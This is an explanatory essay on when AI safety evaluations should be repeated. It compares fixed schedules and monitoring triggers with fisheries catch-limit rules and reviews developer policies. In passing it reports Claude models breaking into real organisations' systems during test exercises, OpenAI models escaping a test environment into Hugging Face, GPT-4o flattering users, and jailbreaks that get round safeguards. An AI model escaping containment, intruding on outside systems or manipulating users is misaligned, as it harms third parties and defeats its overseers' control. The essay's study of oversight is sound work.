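# When to repeat AI safety evaluations: monitoring triggers and fixed schedules

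## Why safety evaluations go out of date

A safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The results inform a safety decision, usually whether to release the system and on what terms. An evaluator might ask a language model to break into a simulated company network and count how many steps of the attack it completes, or send it thousands of harmful requests and record how often it refuses. AI developers test their own systems, and government institutes and independent organisations also run evaluations.

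A safety evaluation describes an AI system as it was when tested. The system may then stay in use for months or years while its developer changes it, people find new uses for it, and attackers learn to get around its safeguards. One way to decide when to test again is to repeat the evaluation at set intervals. Another is to monitor data from the system in use and repeat the evaluation when the data no longer fit the assumptions behind it.

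### Safety evaluations and safety cases

A test result alone does not show that a system is safe. A model that refuses 99 in 100 harmful requests may or may not be safe enough, depending on who sends the requests, how many they send and how harmful its other answers are. Engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers and operators of high-rise buildings have since adopted it. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has grown since 2024.

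*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Its example is a safety case for a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use over the internet. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how much its abilities could increase with later improvements.

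The scope of a safety case is the range of conditions under which its argument holds, and it is the part that matters most for deciding when to repeat the work. Buhl and colleagues say it should specify the system, the setting, the changes that would require an updated safety case, and any time limit, such as two years. Their illustration leaves a margin for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). It leaves a second margin for further training, which they measure against 10% of the original training compute. Once the system has used up these margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

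A capability test examines one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, together with particular tools, prompts and safeguards, and its result applies only to that combination. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what a frontier system can do depends on context, prompting, tool integrations and interactions with other systems. A developer can change all of these without changing the weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly defines a safety case as showing that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context".

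Some evaluations include an expiry date. In November 2025 METR, an independent evaluation organisation, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the past growth of OpenAI's models forward many times, varying the assumed growth rate and starting point, and took the 97.5th percentile as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

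METR judged this level too low for AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to sustain itself outside human control, the two dangers it was studying. It therefore concluded that further development along the trend posed low risk over the next six months. This conclusion assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, including that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The conclusion expired when the six months ended in May 2026, even if nothing had gone wrong, and it never covered other companies' models.

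Feakins and colleagues argue that research on frontier AI safety cases takes the term from safety engineering but leaves out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they design a system and keep revising it until the system is decommissioned. They read the frontier AI literature as focusing on the deployment decision and presenting a system as safe because its developer could not find problems at that point. In aerospace, by contrast, they note that an engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one of the steps. Safety engineers call a document that merely rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and one complained in 2008 of "shelf-ware".

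Feakins and colleagues' criticism is partly about the years before release, since they also want safety cases to shape how developers train models. They acknowledge that existing proposals include continuous monitoring after deployment. Buhl and colleagues had already written in 2024 that a safety case should be a living document, and that developers should track whether its claims remain true in use. The proposals' main shortcoming is a lack of detail, and this gap extends beyond safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues surveyed the open problems of the whole field but left out monitoring and review to keep the scope manageable.

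### Four ways a result expires

The most familiar reason safety evaluations go out of date is that the developer changes the system, for example by retraining the model or connecting it to new tools. An increase in inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task, can also make an evaluation outdated, but it is easier to overlook because the weights stay the same. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no special skill to get the gain. On a set of narrower cyber tasks, AISI found that models solved about 8% only with budgets of 10 million tokens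 or more, so an evaluator who had stopped earlier would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't solve them. A customer who spends more on inference can therefore get a system to do things its evaluation didn't detect, even if the developer changes nothing.

A safety evaluation can go out of date when people change how they use a system, even if the system stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes Anthropic's study of people who use its coding agent. Experienced users moved from approving each action towards letting the agent run, in some sessions for more than forty minutes, although they also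 interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. An evaluation that assumed a person checks every step would not fit those sessions.

Threats change when attackers learn something new. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a team responding to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, posted on social media. The model and most of its users are the same as the day before. The team checks whether the safety case from the time of release allowed for this kind of attack. If it did not, the refusal rates measured before the post no longer apply to anyone who has read it.

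In the remaining case, an assumption was wrong from the start rather than made wrong by a later change. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the testing process itself. Anthropic was running hacking exercises with an outside partner on machines it believed had no internet access. The machines were online, and three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and Anthropic identified them on 24 July.

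Human review of an agent's actions may be another such assumption. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure does not prove that people let dangerous ones through, and Anthropic published it in support of asking users less often. Still, a safety case that relies on users to stop risky actions needs better evidence than the fact that they are prompted. It is also hard to tell whether users read the prompts carefully at first and then stopped, or whether the assumption was never true.

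Monitoring that compares new data with earlier data can miss a fault that was present from the first day, because the earlier data contain it too. To find such a fault, someone has to compare the data with what the evaluation assumed, not just with how the system behaved last month.

### Triggers and schedules

A *fixed schedule* requires repeating the evaluation at set intervals, such as every six months, whatever monitoring shows. A *change trigger* starts a reassessment when the developer alters the system itself, for example by giving it more compute or new tools. Buhl and colleagues allow for updates at regular intervals, in response to events, or both. AI companies and lawmakers have begun to write their own rules.

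An *out-of-range trigger* starts a reassessment when a *monitoring signal* leaves its *plausible range*. A monitoring signal is a quantity measured repeatedly while the system is in use, such as the number of confirmed unauthorised actions per week. Its plausible range is the set of values allowed by the assumptions behind the last evaluation. For example, suppose that pre-release tests and the expected amount of use imply between zero and four confirmed unauthorised actions a week. Eleven in a week would start a reassessment, while two would not, although two would hardly prove that the system is safe. Fisheries managers have a similar rule and call the conditions that set it off "exceptional circumstances".

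The developer has to fix the range before the data arrive, because afterwards it is too easy to think of reasons why eleven should have been expected. METR's ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes was fixed in advance, so a later measurement could have contradicted it. It is not quite a plausible range in the sense used here, because it concerns test results for successive models rather than a signal from one system in use.

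A change trigger responds to something the developer did, while an out-of-range trigger responds to outside evidence, whether or not the developer did anything. OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 involved both kinds of evidence. OpenAI evaluated the model again before launch because it was changing. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday. By Sunday, it was clear from user feedback and other early signals that the model was validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger, and on Monday the company began to restore the earlier version.

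The reassessment prompted by the change missed the problem, and evidence from use exposed it within days. People made the decision after reading the feedback, and OpenAI's account mentions no range set beforehand, so this was not strictly an out-of-range trigger. OpenAI was also fortunate that the fault was one users notice. A *silent change* is one that invalidates an evaluation without moving any monitored signal. If the update had made the model worse in a way users enjoyed or could not see, the same feedback might have stayed flat or even improved. This happened on a small scale before launch, when trial users approved of the update.

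A fixed schedule takes as much effort in a quiet period as in a turbulent one, and with a six-month interval, a change in the second week can go untested for more than five months. An out-of-range trigger avoids both problems as long as the change shows up in a monitored signal. But it can't detect a change in something nobody measures, and a long period without alarms may mean only that the signals were badly chosen.

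Scheduled evaluations do not depend on monitoring signals, so they can reveal changes that produce no signal, but only if the tests cover what changed. Repeating GPT-4o's pre-launch tests every month would not have revealed its sycophancy, because those tests did not measure it.

For about three months, Anthropic did not notice that machines meant to be offline had internet access. It began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, not because of a schedule or an alarm of its own. The review found all three incidents within two days, and the evidence had been in the transcripts since April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic later wrote that checking every route to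 the internet beforehand, watching the evaluation logs in real time or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

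## How fisheries managers decide when to redo their tests

Fisheries managers cannot count the fish directly, so they set catch limits using computer models of the fish population. A model that fitted the evidence when scientists built it can become inaccurate as the climate, the fish or the fleets change. Several international fishing bodies now specify in advance which data would be surprising enough to make them re-examine their models. These rules are out-of-range triggers, and the bodies' meeting papers record what set them off and what managers did next.

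### Policy as an experiment

The rules grew out of adaptive management, an approach that treats a policy as an experiment and corrects it as monitoring data come in. The work most often cited for it is C. S. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, contrast the approach with the usual planning under American environmental law, in which an agency predicts a project's effects, decides how to reduce them and goes ahead. An adaptive manager also monitors what happens and changes the plan accordingly.

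Adaptive managers also predict the outcome of each option before choosing one. This distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error, in which people change course only once a problem is obvious and may never learn what caused it. Nie and Schultz describe an active form, with controls and replication, and a passive form, in which managers adjust their actions as data arrive but have no study design that would let them work out why things changed. The passive form is more common in natural resource management.

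Fisheries scientists can run experiments on simulated fish instead of real ones. A commission that manages a single stock of tuna has nothing to compare it with, whereas a forester can treat one area and leave a similar one alone. The stock could also take decades to recover from a failed experiment.

### Testing a rule on simulated fisheries

Fisheries managers test a *management procedure*, a rule fixed in advance that turns monitoring data into a catch limit. *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies* (Bessell-Browne, 2025) divides a procedure into three parts: a monitoring programme, indicators that scientists calculate from the data, and a decision rule that converts the indicators into action.

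The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO) adopted a simple procedure for Greenland halibut in 2010. NAFO wrote the decision rule as a formula:

next year's limit = this year's limit × (1 + λ × slope)

The slope is the recent trend in the quantity of fish that surveys find. The multiplier λ is 2 when the trend is downward and 1 when it is upward, so the limit falls faster than it rises. The limit may not change by more than 5% in a year. If the surveys showed a decline of 2% a year, the limit would fall by 4%. A decline of 4% a year would give an 8% cut, which the cap reduces to 5%.

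Because nobody can tell from the formula alone whether it would protect the halibut, scientists test it using *management strategy evaluation*, which simulates how management procedures would perform in many possible states of the fishery. Punt et al. (2014) describe it as a way to compare combinations of data collection, analysis and decision rule by how well they meet the managers' objectives, and add that its value depends on how well the simulations represent uncertainty.

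The work needs an objective that a computer can check. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), for example, aims for a 50% probability that by 2035 the stock will have recovered to 30% of its size before fishing began.

Scientists then build many simulated fisheries, called operating models. They fit the models to historical data but vary uncertain assumptions, such as how many young fish a depleted stock can produce or how much catch goes unreported. CCSBT has a main group of these models, the reference set, and a second group of mostly pessimistic scenarios that show how a procedure performs under unfavorable conditions.

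Next they run each candidate procedure on each simulated fishery. *Review and Update of the State-Space Management Strategy Evaluation for Greenland Halibut* (Regular, Varkey and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop. The computer models the halibut population and generates the data a survey would have collected. The candidate procedure turns those data into a catch limit without access to the true number of fish. The computer then updates the population and the fishery, and the next simulated year begins.

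After many runs, the scientists compare the candidate procedures. CCSBT chose its current one, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019. Preece, Davies and Hillary (2020), in *Meta-rules*, report that in the pessimistic scenarios it left more spawning fish than the other candidates in the unluckiest runs (those at the fifth percentile). It was also the least likely to raise the catch limit and then have to cut it.

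The simulations also supply the plausible range. They generate survey results and catch rates for each future year under the chosen procedure, and CCSBT takes the middle 95% of these values as the range. When a real observation falls outside it, either something unlikely has happened or the real fishery differs from all the simulated ones used to test the procedure. In the second case, the good test results may not apply to the real fishery.

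This range depends on how managers behave as well as on the fish. The simulated fleets catch what the procedure allows, which affects how many fish remain for later surveys to find. If real boats catch much more than that, the range no longer applies to the real fishery. CCSBT therefore checks each year whether catches have exceeded the limit, and NAFO checks whether managers used the procedure to set the limit.

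Scientists can use the same simulations to test whether an alarm would work. They can simulate a change in the fishery, such as young fish dying at twice the expected rate, and count how often each signal leaves its range and how many years that takes. A signal that rarely leaves its range in these simulations makes a poor alarm, even if it is cheap to collect. Carruthers and Hordyk have proposed using simulations this way to find which signals reveal that a fishery has changed.

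### The southern bluefin tuna rule

CCSBT is unusual among the five international tuna commissions because it manages one species throughout its range, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025). In 2004, before it had a management procedure in use, its scientists began discussing how to handle surprises. They called the rules for doing so *metarules* because they govern when to follow the main rule and when to set it aside.

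Basson and Polacheck (2005), in *Metarules and implementation*, recount what a workshop in Busan had concluded the year before. The scientists there did not think they could list every possible surprise and the right response to each. They considered it more important to agree on a process for deciding whether circumstances were exceptional, and on a time by which someone had to respond. They proposed a look at the data every year, a full stock assessment every three years and a review of the management procedure every nine. (A stock assessment estimates the state of the population afresh from all the evidence, while a management procedure uses only a few chosen signals.)

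Basson and Polacheck objected that this plan mixed emergencies with routine improvement. Scientists can spend several years revising a procedure while managers keep using the old one. In an emergency, the catch limit itself is too risky, and managers have to override it at once. Basson and Polacheck wanted to reserve metarules for emergencies. To prevent their use for "tinkering", they suggested requiring a minimum response, for example a catch limit at least 25% below the one the procedure gave.

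The case against small adjustments applies to any tested rule. The simulations measured how a procedure performs when managers follow it consistently. Managers who retune or override it whenever new data arrive are following a different, untested procedure, so the simulation results are a poor guide to how it will perform.

They also doubted that anyone would need an emergency increase in catches. A growing stock would raise the next limit anyway, and southern bluefin live so long that the extra fish would probably still be there to catch.

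The current rule, in CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, combines an annual check with two fixed schedules, the longer of which is now six years.

| Interval | What the scientific committee does | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Reviews the monitoring signals, the fishing operations and the catches | Whether there is evidence of exceptional circumstances |
| Every three years | Carries out a full stock assessment | Whether the stock is far outside the simulated possibilities |
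| Every six years | Reviews the management procedure | Whether the procedure is on track or CCSBT needs a new one |

The committee also calculates a new catch limit every three years, and the rule schedules the assessment and the procedure review for other years. An alarm can trigger an earlier procedure review.

The Cape Town Procedure has only three inputs, and CCSBT does not change the procedure after adopting it. The first is gene-tagging, in which scientists take tissue from two-year-old fish, release the fish and look for the same DNA among fish caught later. If they find few matches, there must be many young fish. The second is close-kin analysis, which uses DNA to find pairs of parents and offspring, and pairs of half-siblings. These pairs become rarer as the number of adults grows. The third is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats, meaning how many fish they catch for a given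 amount of fishing.

*Exceptional circumstances* are conditions outside those the scientists simulated. The clearest example is a gene-tagging estimate or a catch rate outside the 95% range from 2019. Other examples in CCSBT's metarules are new knowledge that would appreciably change the simulated fisheries, and missing data that make it impossible to calculate a limit. The list is not exhaustive, and the committee decides whether circumstances are exceptional.

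Once the committee has found exceptional circumstances, it must judge in the same year how severe they are and how much they affect the procedure's performance. In a mild case, it may leave the catch limit alone and ask for more data or a review of the procedure. If the limit looks dangerously high, the scientists carry out an urgent assessment to determine the minimum percentage by which the limit must be set below the procedure's figure. The metarules drop the 25% that Basson and Polacheck had suggested, and also provide for raising a limit that is too low. The committee advises the commission of member governments, which makes the decision.

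### What the annual checks found

CCSBT's metarules describe a case from 2012, when an earlier management procedure was in force. An aerial survey of young fish produced a very low figure, at the edge of the simulated range. The simulations had included periods of poor breeding, and the procedure had coped with them. The committee recommended no change to the catch limit that year and asked for further analysis of the environment and the fishery.

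The best-documented case began in 2019, when the committee noticed that the Japanese catch rate for 2018 was extremely high. Preece and colleagues reported in 2020 that the boats no longer fished in some squares of the ocean, and that the statistical model used to fill in the missing values had predicted very high catch rates for several of them. The spike disappeared when the scientists calculated the index by other methods, so it had come from the measurement rather than a sudden abundance of tuna.

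The committee had to calculate a new catch limit in 2020, before anyone could properly repair the index. Its technical group kept the faulty index because the scientists had tested the procedure with it. The catch rate was neither high enough to raise the limit nor low enough to reduce it. A trial calculation with a provisional repair gave a slightly higher limit, so keeping the faulty index was, if anything, the cautious choice. The scientists had also simulated the procedure without the 2018 value and seen no disastrous results.

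Preece and colleagues rated the severity as low and recommended a new index in time for the next calculation in 2022. CCSBT adopted one that year after further simulation tests, about three years after the first warning. That delay was acceptable because the fish grows slowly and the catch limit changes every three years.

The new index did not solve the underlying problem. The Japanese fleet continued to fish in fewer places, and the index again gave high values for squares where nobody had fished, this time in 2022, 2023 and 2024. By 2025 the index was at its highest since the series began in 1969. Boats may also have been keeping or targeting more small fish, which would raise the catch rate even if the stock had not grown.

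Scientists from two member countries, Australia and Japan, checked these data separately before the committee met in 2025. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) is Australia's check, and *A check of operating model predictions from the viewpoint of implementation* (Takahashi and Itoh, 2025) is Japan's. The two teams used the same 95% range but did not always reach the same conclusion.

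| What they checked | Situation in 2025 | Preece and colleagues | Takahashi and Itoh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longline catch rate for 2024 | At the upper edge of the 95% range | An exceptional circumstance, or on the edge of one | Barely inside the range, so no exceptional circumstances |
| Gene-tagging | Less money and a changed programme | Exceptional circumstance with high impact | Latest estimate inside the range, so no exceptional circumstances |
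| Close-kin samples from adult fish | Very few for three seasons, then a partial recovery | A concern, but not exceptional | Withdrew the warning they had given a year earlier |
| Indonesian fishing grounds | Catch moving away from the spawning ground | Not exceptional, but more data needed | New warning for future years |
| Total catch in 2024 | Below the limit | No concern | No concern |

The disagreement was over how to treat a catch rate on the boundary of the range. Takahashi and Itoh applied the range as written. Preece and colleagues also considered the empty squares and the small fish, which made them doubt what the catch rate meant. They assessed severity separately for the stock and for the catch limit. The risk to the stock was low because a high catch rate suggests plenty of fish, but the effect on the catch limit was high because this index was the main reason the procedure was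 about to recommend an increase.

The comparison also had a technical weakness because it mixed two indices. The range came from 2019 simulations that used the old index, while the observation came from the index that replaced it in 2022. The two follow similar trends, but when a value is only just inside the range, a small difference between them could put it outside. A body that changes how it measures a signal may also need to recalculate the plausible range.

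The longline catch rate was high, but a trolling survey of one-year-old fish had given low results since 2017. The Cape Town Procedure does not use the trolling survey, but both teams reported it, and Takahashi and Itoh suggested that young fish might have changed where they live or migrate. If so, the gene-tagging estimates might also become less reliable. The annual check covers more signals than the procedure does, so it can reveal conflicts that the catch-limit formula cannot detect.

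Both teams advised keeping the catch limits. CCSBT's members have access to the code and data, so Takahashi and Itoh ran the procedure themselves and got the same limit for 2027 to 2029 as the Australian scientists had.

The committee's most serious finding in 2025 was about the monitoring itself. CCSBT had cut funding for gene-tagging and changed how the programme would run in 2025 and 2026. Preece and colleagues pointed out that the procedure would need new computer code to use the altered data, which amounted to a new procedure that nobody had tested. They had treated an earlier gap, when poor fishing and the COVID-19 pandemic stopped the tagging in 2020, as much less serious because the scientists had designed the procedure to keep working when a year of data was missing.

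The committee agreed that the changes were an exceptional circumstance, as CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025) records. It nevertheless confirmed the limit of 20,647 tonnes for 2026 and recommended 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the procedure allows. It urged the commission to restore the programme and said that otherwise it would have to test how the procedure performs without the programme. Such testing would be difficult in 2026 because the scientists would still be finishing new software. That October, the members agreed to fully fund "a key stock monitoring program" again, according to Mongabay, which does not name the programme, though it was presumably gene-tagging.

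In 2026 the previous year's catch rate was high enough for the committee to declare exceptional circumstances outright. A stock assessment was also scheduled for 2026, so the committee had separate evidence for judging the risk. CCSBT reports that the assessment put the stock at 28% of its original reproductive output (range 21% to 37%), compared with 23% three years earlier. Projections showed the stock reaching its 2035 target by 2028. The committee judged the risk low and left its advice on the catch limit unchanged.

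The six-year review of the procedure is due in 2027. The committee has recommended adding climate change scenarios to the simulated fisheries, according to CCSBT's *Provisional Agenda*. Conditions that would count as exceptional today could then fall within the range the scientists have tested.

None of these alarms led to an immediate change in the catch limit, and CCSBT says the same of the other exceptional circumstances it found under its earlier procedure. In most cases, this was probably because the surprising values indicated more fish than expected, or because the scientists had already tested the procedure against the problem. Reluctance to act could also have played a part, since catch limits are worth a lot of money to the member countries. The alarms led to a new index, the pressure to restore gene-tagging and, after the aerial survey stopped, a new management procedure. They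 are weaker evidence about what CCSBT would do if the data showed the stock collapsing.

### Greenland halibut: a rule with more numbers

NAFO leaves less to the judgement of its scientists. NAFO's *Recommendation from the FC Working Group on Greenland Halibut Management Strategy Evaluation* (2011) introduced a protocol for observations outside the simulated possibilities. A draft revision that NAFO published in 2018 lists three criteria, and any of these would count as exceptional circumstances:

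- More than one result is missing in five years from a survey that weighs heavily in the catch-limit formula, or more than two from a survey with less weight. Three surveys are in the first group and two in the second.
- The combined survey index is above or below the range that contains 90% of the simulated values.
- Managers set a catch limit that did not come from the management procedure.

NAFO's rule is more sensitive than CCSBT's because its range is narrower. If the simulated fisheries are accurate, about one value in ten will fall outside a 90% range by chance, compared with one in twenty for a 95% range. In 2025, CCSBT's committee had to argue about how much monitoring it could lose before its procedure was no longer the one it had tested. NAFO's limits on missing surveys settle that question in advance. The Atlantic tuna commission reproduced the protocol in a paper for one of its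 meetings (ICCAT 2019).

Exact thresholds do not help when the data are missing. In 2013 NAFO's scientists had to compare actual halibut catches with the simulated ones, but they had no catch estimates for 2011 or 2012. One family of models had predicted a 2012 catch of between 15,794 and 18,100 tonnes. The scientists could not tell whether the real catch was in that range, so they reported that they could not determine whether exceptional circumstances existed. This was better than assuming there was no problem, although it left managers without a check on an important assumption for two years.

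NAFO also combined its trigger with a fixed schedule. *Evaluating exceptional circumstances in the context of the Greenland halibut management strategy* (Shelton and Healey, 2011) explains that the first procedure would set catch limits from 2011 to 2014, and that NAFO would then review it in full whether or not the trigger had been met.

Other tuna commissions have adopted the annual check. ICCAT's *NALB MSE* describes one for North Atlantic albacore under a 2021 protocol and reports that ICCAT has not invoked exceptional circumstances since 2022. The Indian Ocean commission adopted a check for bigeye tuna, and Preece and Williams (2023) list the same three stages that CCSBT uses: looking for evidence, judging its severity, and recommending a response.

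### What the method needs

An out-of-range trigger needs a model that forecasts the monitoring data from a set of assumptions. CCSBT can tell when a catch rate is too high for its assumptions because it has simulated what they imply for each year. An AI developer would need a similar model, even if it is much cruder. METR's worst-case forecast for OpenAI's models is at the same percentile as the upper end of CCSBT's 95% range, but METR produced it by extending a single past trend. Fisheries scientists model how fish breed and die and how boats catch them, and they vary each of these. A catch rate outside their range is therefore more likely to suggest which assumption has failed than a result above METR's forecast would be.

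The method also needs the same data, collected in the same way, for as long as the rule is in force. The southern bluefin catch rate record covers more than fifty years, but it still misled people once the fleet stopped visiting parts of the ocean. AI developers can collect data every day instead of once a year, but their records are short, and a new model or a new way of counting incidents can make this month's figures hard to compare with last month's.

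Someone must also be obliged to respond. CCSBT's scientists have to carry out the check every year and report the result, but the commission only has to consider their advice. Nie and Schultz studied how binding such obligations are on US federal land. They define a trigger as a "pre-negotiated commitment" that specifies what an agency will do if monitoring shows a particular result. A trigger could call for extra protection or slower extraction (a yellow light), or mark a legal standard that the agency may not violate (a red light).

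Nie and Schultz examined eight cases involving endangered species, wildlife, oil and gas, forests and rangeland. Some of the triggers committed the agency to detailed, legally binding actions, while others were vague and led only to a list of measures it might take. They concluded that most of the plans were really contingency planning, in which an agency responds to a bad result without learning what caused it. This is part of the reason adaptive management has a poor record in practice.

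Agencies have a reason to prefer vague triggers, since they generally want to keep their freedom to decide. Nie and Schultz give the example of the US Forest Service, whose 2005 and 2008 planning rules adopted the language of adaptive management but also exempted forest plans from environmental analysis and removed a standard that protected wildlife populations. The agency said it needed flexibility to respond to new science, but some critics thought it was using adaptive management as an excuse to escape its obligations.

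A trigger can limit this freedom because the agency makes its promise before it knows what keeping it will require. Courts have let adaptive plans go ahead when the agency could show that the whole plan would meet the agency's legal duties, and Nie and Schultz found that agencies can make their monitoring and responses enforceable if they choose to. Much of the controversy was over how cautious the trigger points should be, and even people who supported triggers disagreed about this.

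Nie and Schultz recommend setting enforceable responses with deadlines, publicly explaining each trigger point, and stating clearly at the outset who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring. CCSBT had most of this in writing when it reduced the gene-tagging budget, but it had no long-term arrangement to pay for the data its procedure needed.

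## What AI developers and laws require now

The fisheries commissions CCSBT and NAFO publish the values that would make them re-examine their models. AI developers and lawmakers mostly require reassessment on a fixed schedule or when the AI model changes. Several of their rules also require a new assessment when evidence undermines the old one, but the developer decides when that has happened. Anthropic has set one numerical threshold in advance, and in November 2026 it announced that it had reached that threshold.

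The rules also differ in what a developer has to repeat. Some require new tests, others require a new written analysis that can draw on earlier tests, and others require only a review of company policy. A developer could therefore meet an annual deadline without testing any model again.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The first version required tests each time a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer doubles both, effective compute grows fourfold. The three-month rule covered improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which use little extra compute.

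Anthropic missed the three-month deadline within the first year. It reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and says the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) then extended the interval to six months because, according to the company, the shorter interval had made teams concentrate on testing often instead of thoroughly. Anthropic had also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. This finding fits its explanation, but Anthropic also had an interest in a longer interval because it had just missed a deadline.

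The 2024 version kept the fourfold rule but replaced six calendar months with six months of "accumulated post-training enhancements". Taken literally, this meant that a model nobody had improved would never become due for testing, however long it stayed in use. The six-month rule was therefore closer to a trigger based on changes to the model than to a fixed schedule, with months as a rough unit of improvement.

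Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, replaced both parts with a promise of a Risk Report every three to six months. A Risk Report describes what the company's models can do, what protections the company has in place, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. The first appeared in February 2026 and another, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

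Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and is the version in use in late 2026, adds two change triggers to the schedule. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research.

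These triggers no longer contain a number, so Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable". Under the old rule, an outsider who knew a model's effective compute could work out whether a test was due.

The schedule can also leave a model out of Risk Reports for more than six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report has a coverage date of 1 January and comes out on 31 January. A model that Anthropic starts using on 2 January might not appear in a report until the end of July, almost seven months later, unless it sets off one of the change triggers. The next report must then discuss whether any decision to use such a model internally was reasonable.

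In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It explained that these tests could miss new risks or trigger stronger protections too early, and that its most accurate tests kept changing. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anyone setting an out-of-range trigger would face the same difficulty.

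### OpenAI's framework and the July 2026 incident

The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, also used a compute rule, calling for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, replaced this with a broader rule that covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach one of the company's capability thresholds, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the resulting risks. An old model can come under the rule again if OpenAI changes how it can be used, for example by letting customers fine-tune it.

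After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would take its findings to its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group under the existing framework. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The announcement did not include new rules on when to repeat evaluations.

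OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's concern to the incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

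An out-of-range trigger would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. The monitoring gives the company signals it lacked before, but it would still need to decide which values call for a new evaluation.

OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has sections on model reports, serious incidents and periodic assessment of the framework itself. It sorts risks into cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice uses the same four categories, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with that code in mind.

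### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was much like Anthropic's original rule. The company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later versions of the framework dropped these figures. The September 2025 version calls for a risk assessment when Google first releases a new frontier model to the public. Google assesses later versions of that model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

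The framework also uses an "alert threshold", which the February 2025 version explains most clearly. This is a test result indicating that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The threshold depends on the interval between tests. If Google tested half as often, it would have to set the threshold at a lower score, because a model would have more time to improve between rounds. The threshold is fixed in advance, but it applies to test scores, which Google sees only after it has decided to run a test.

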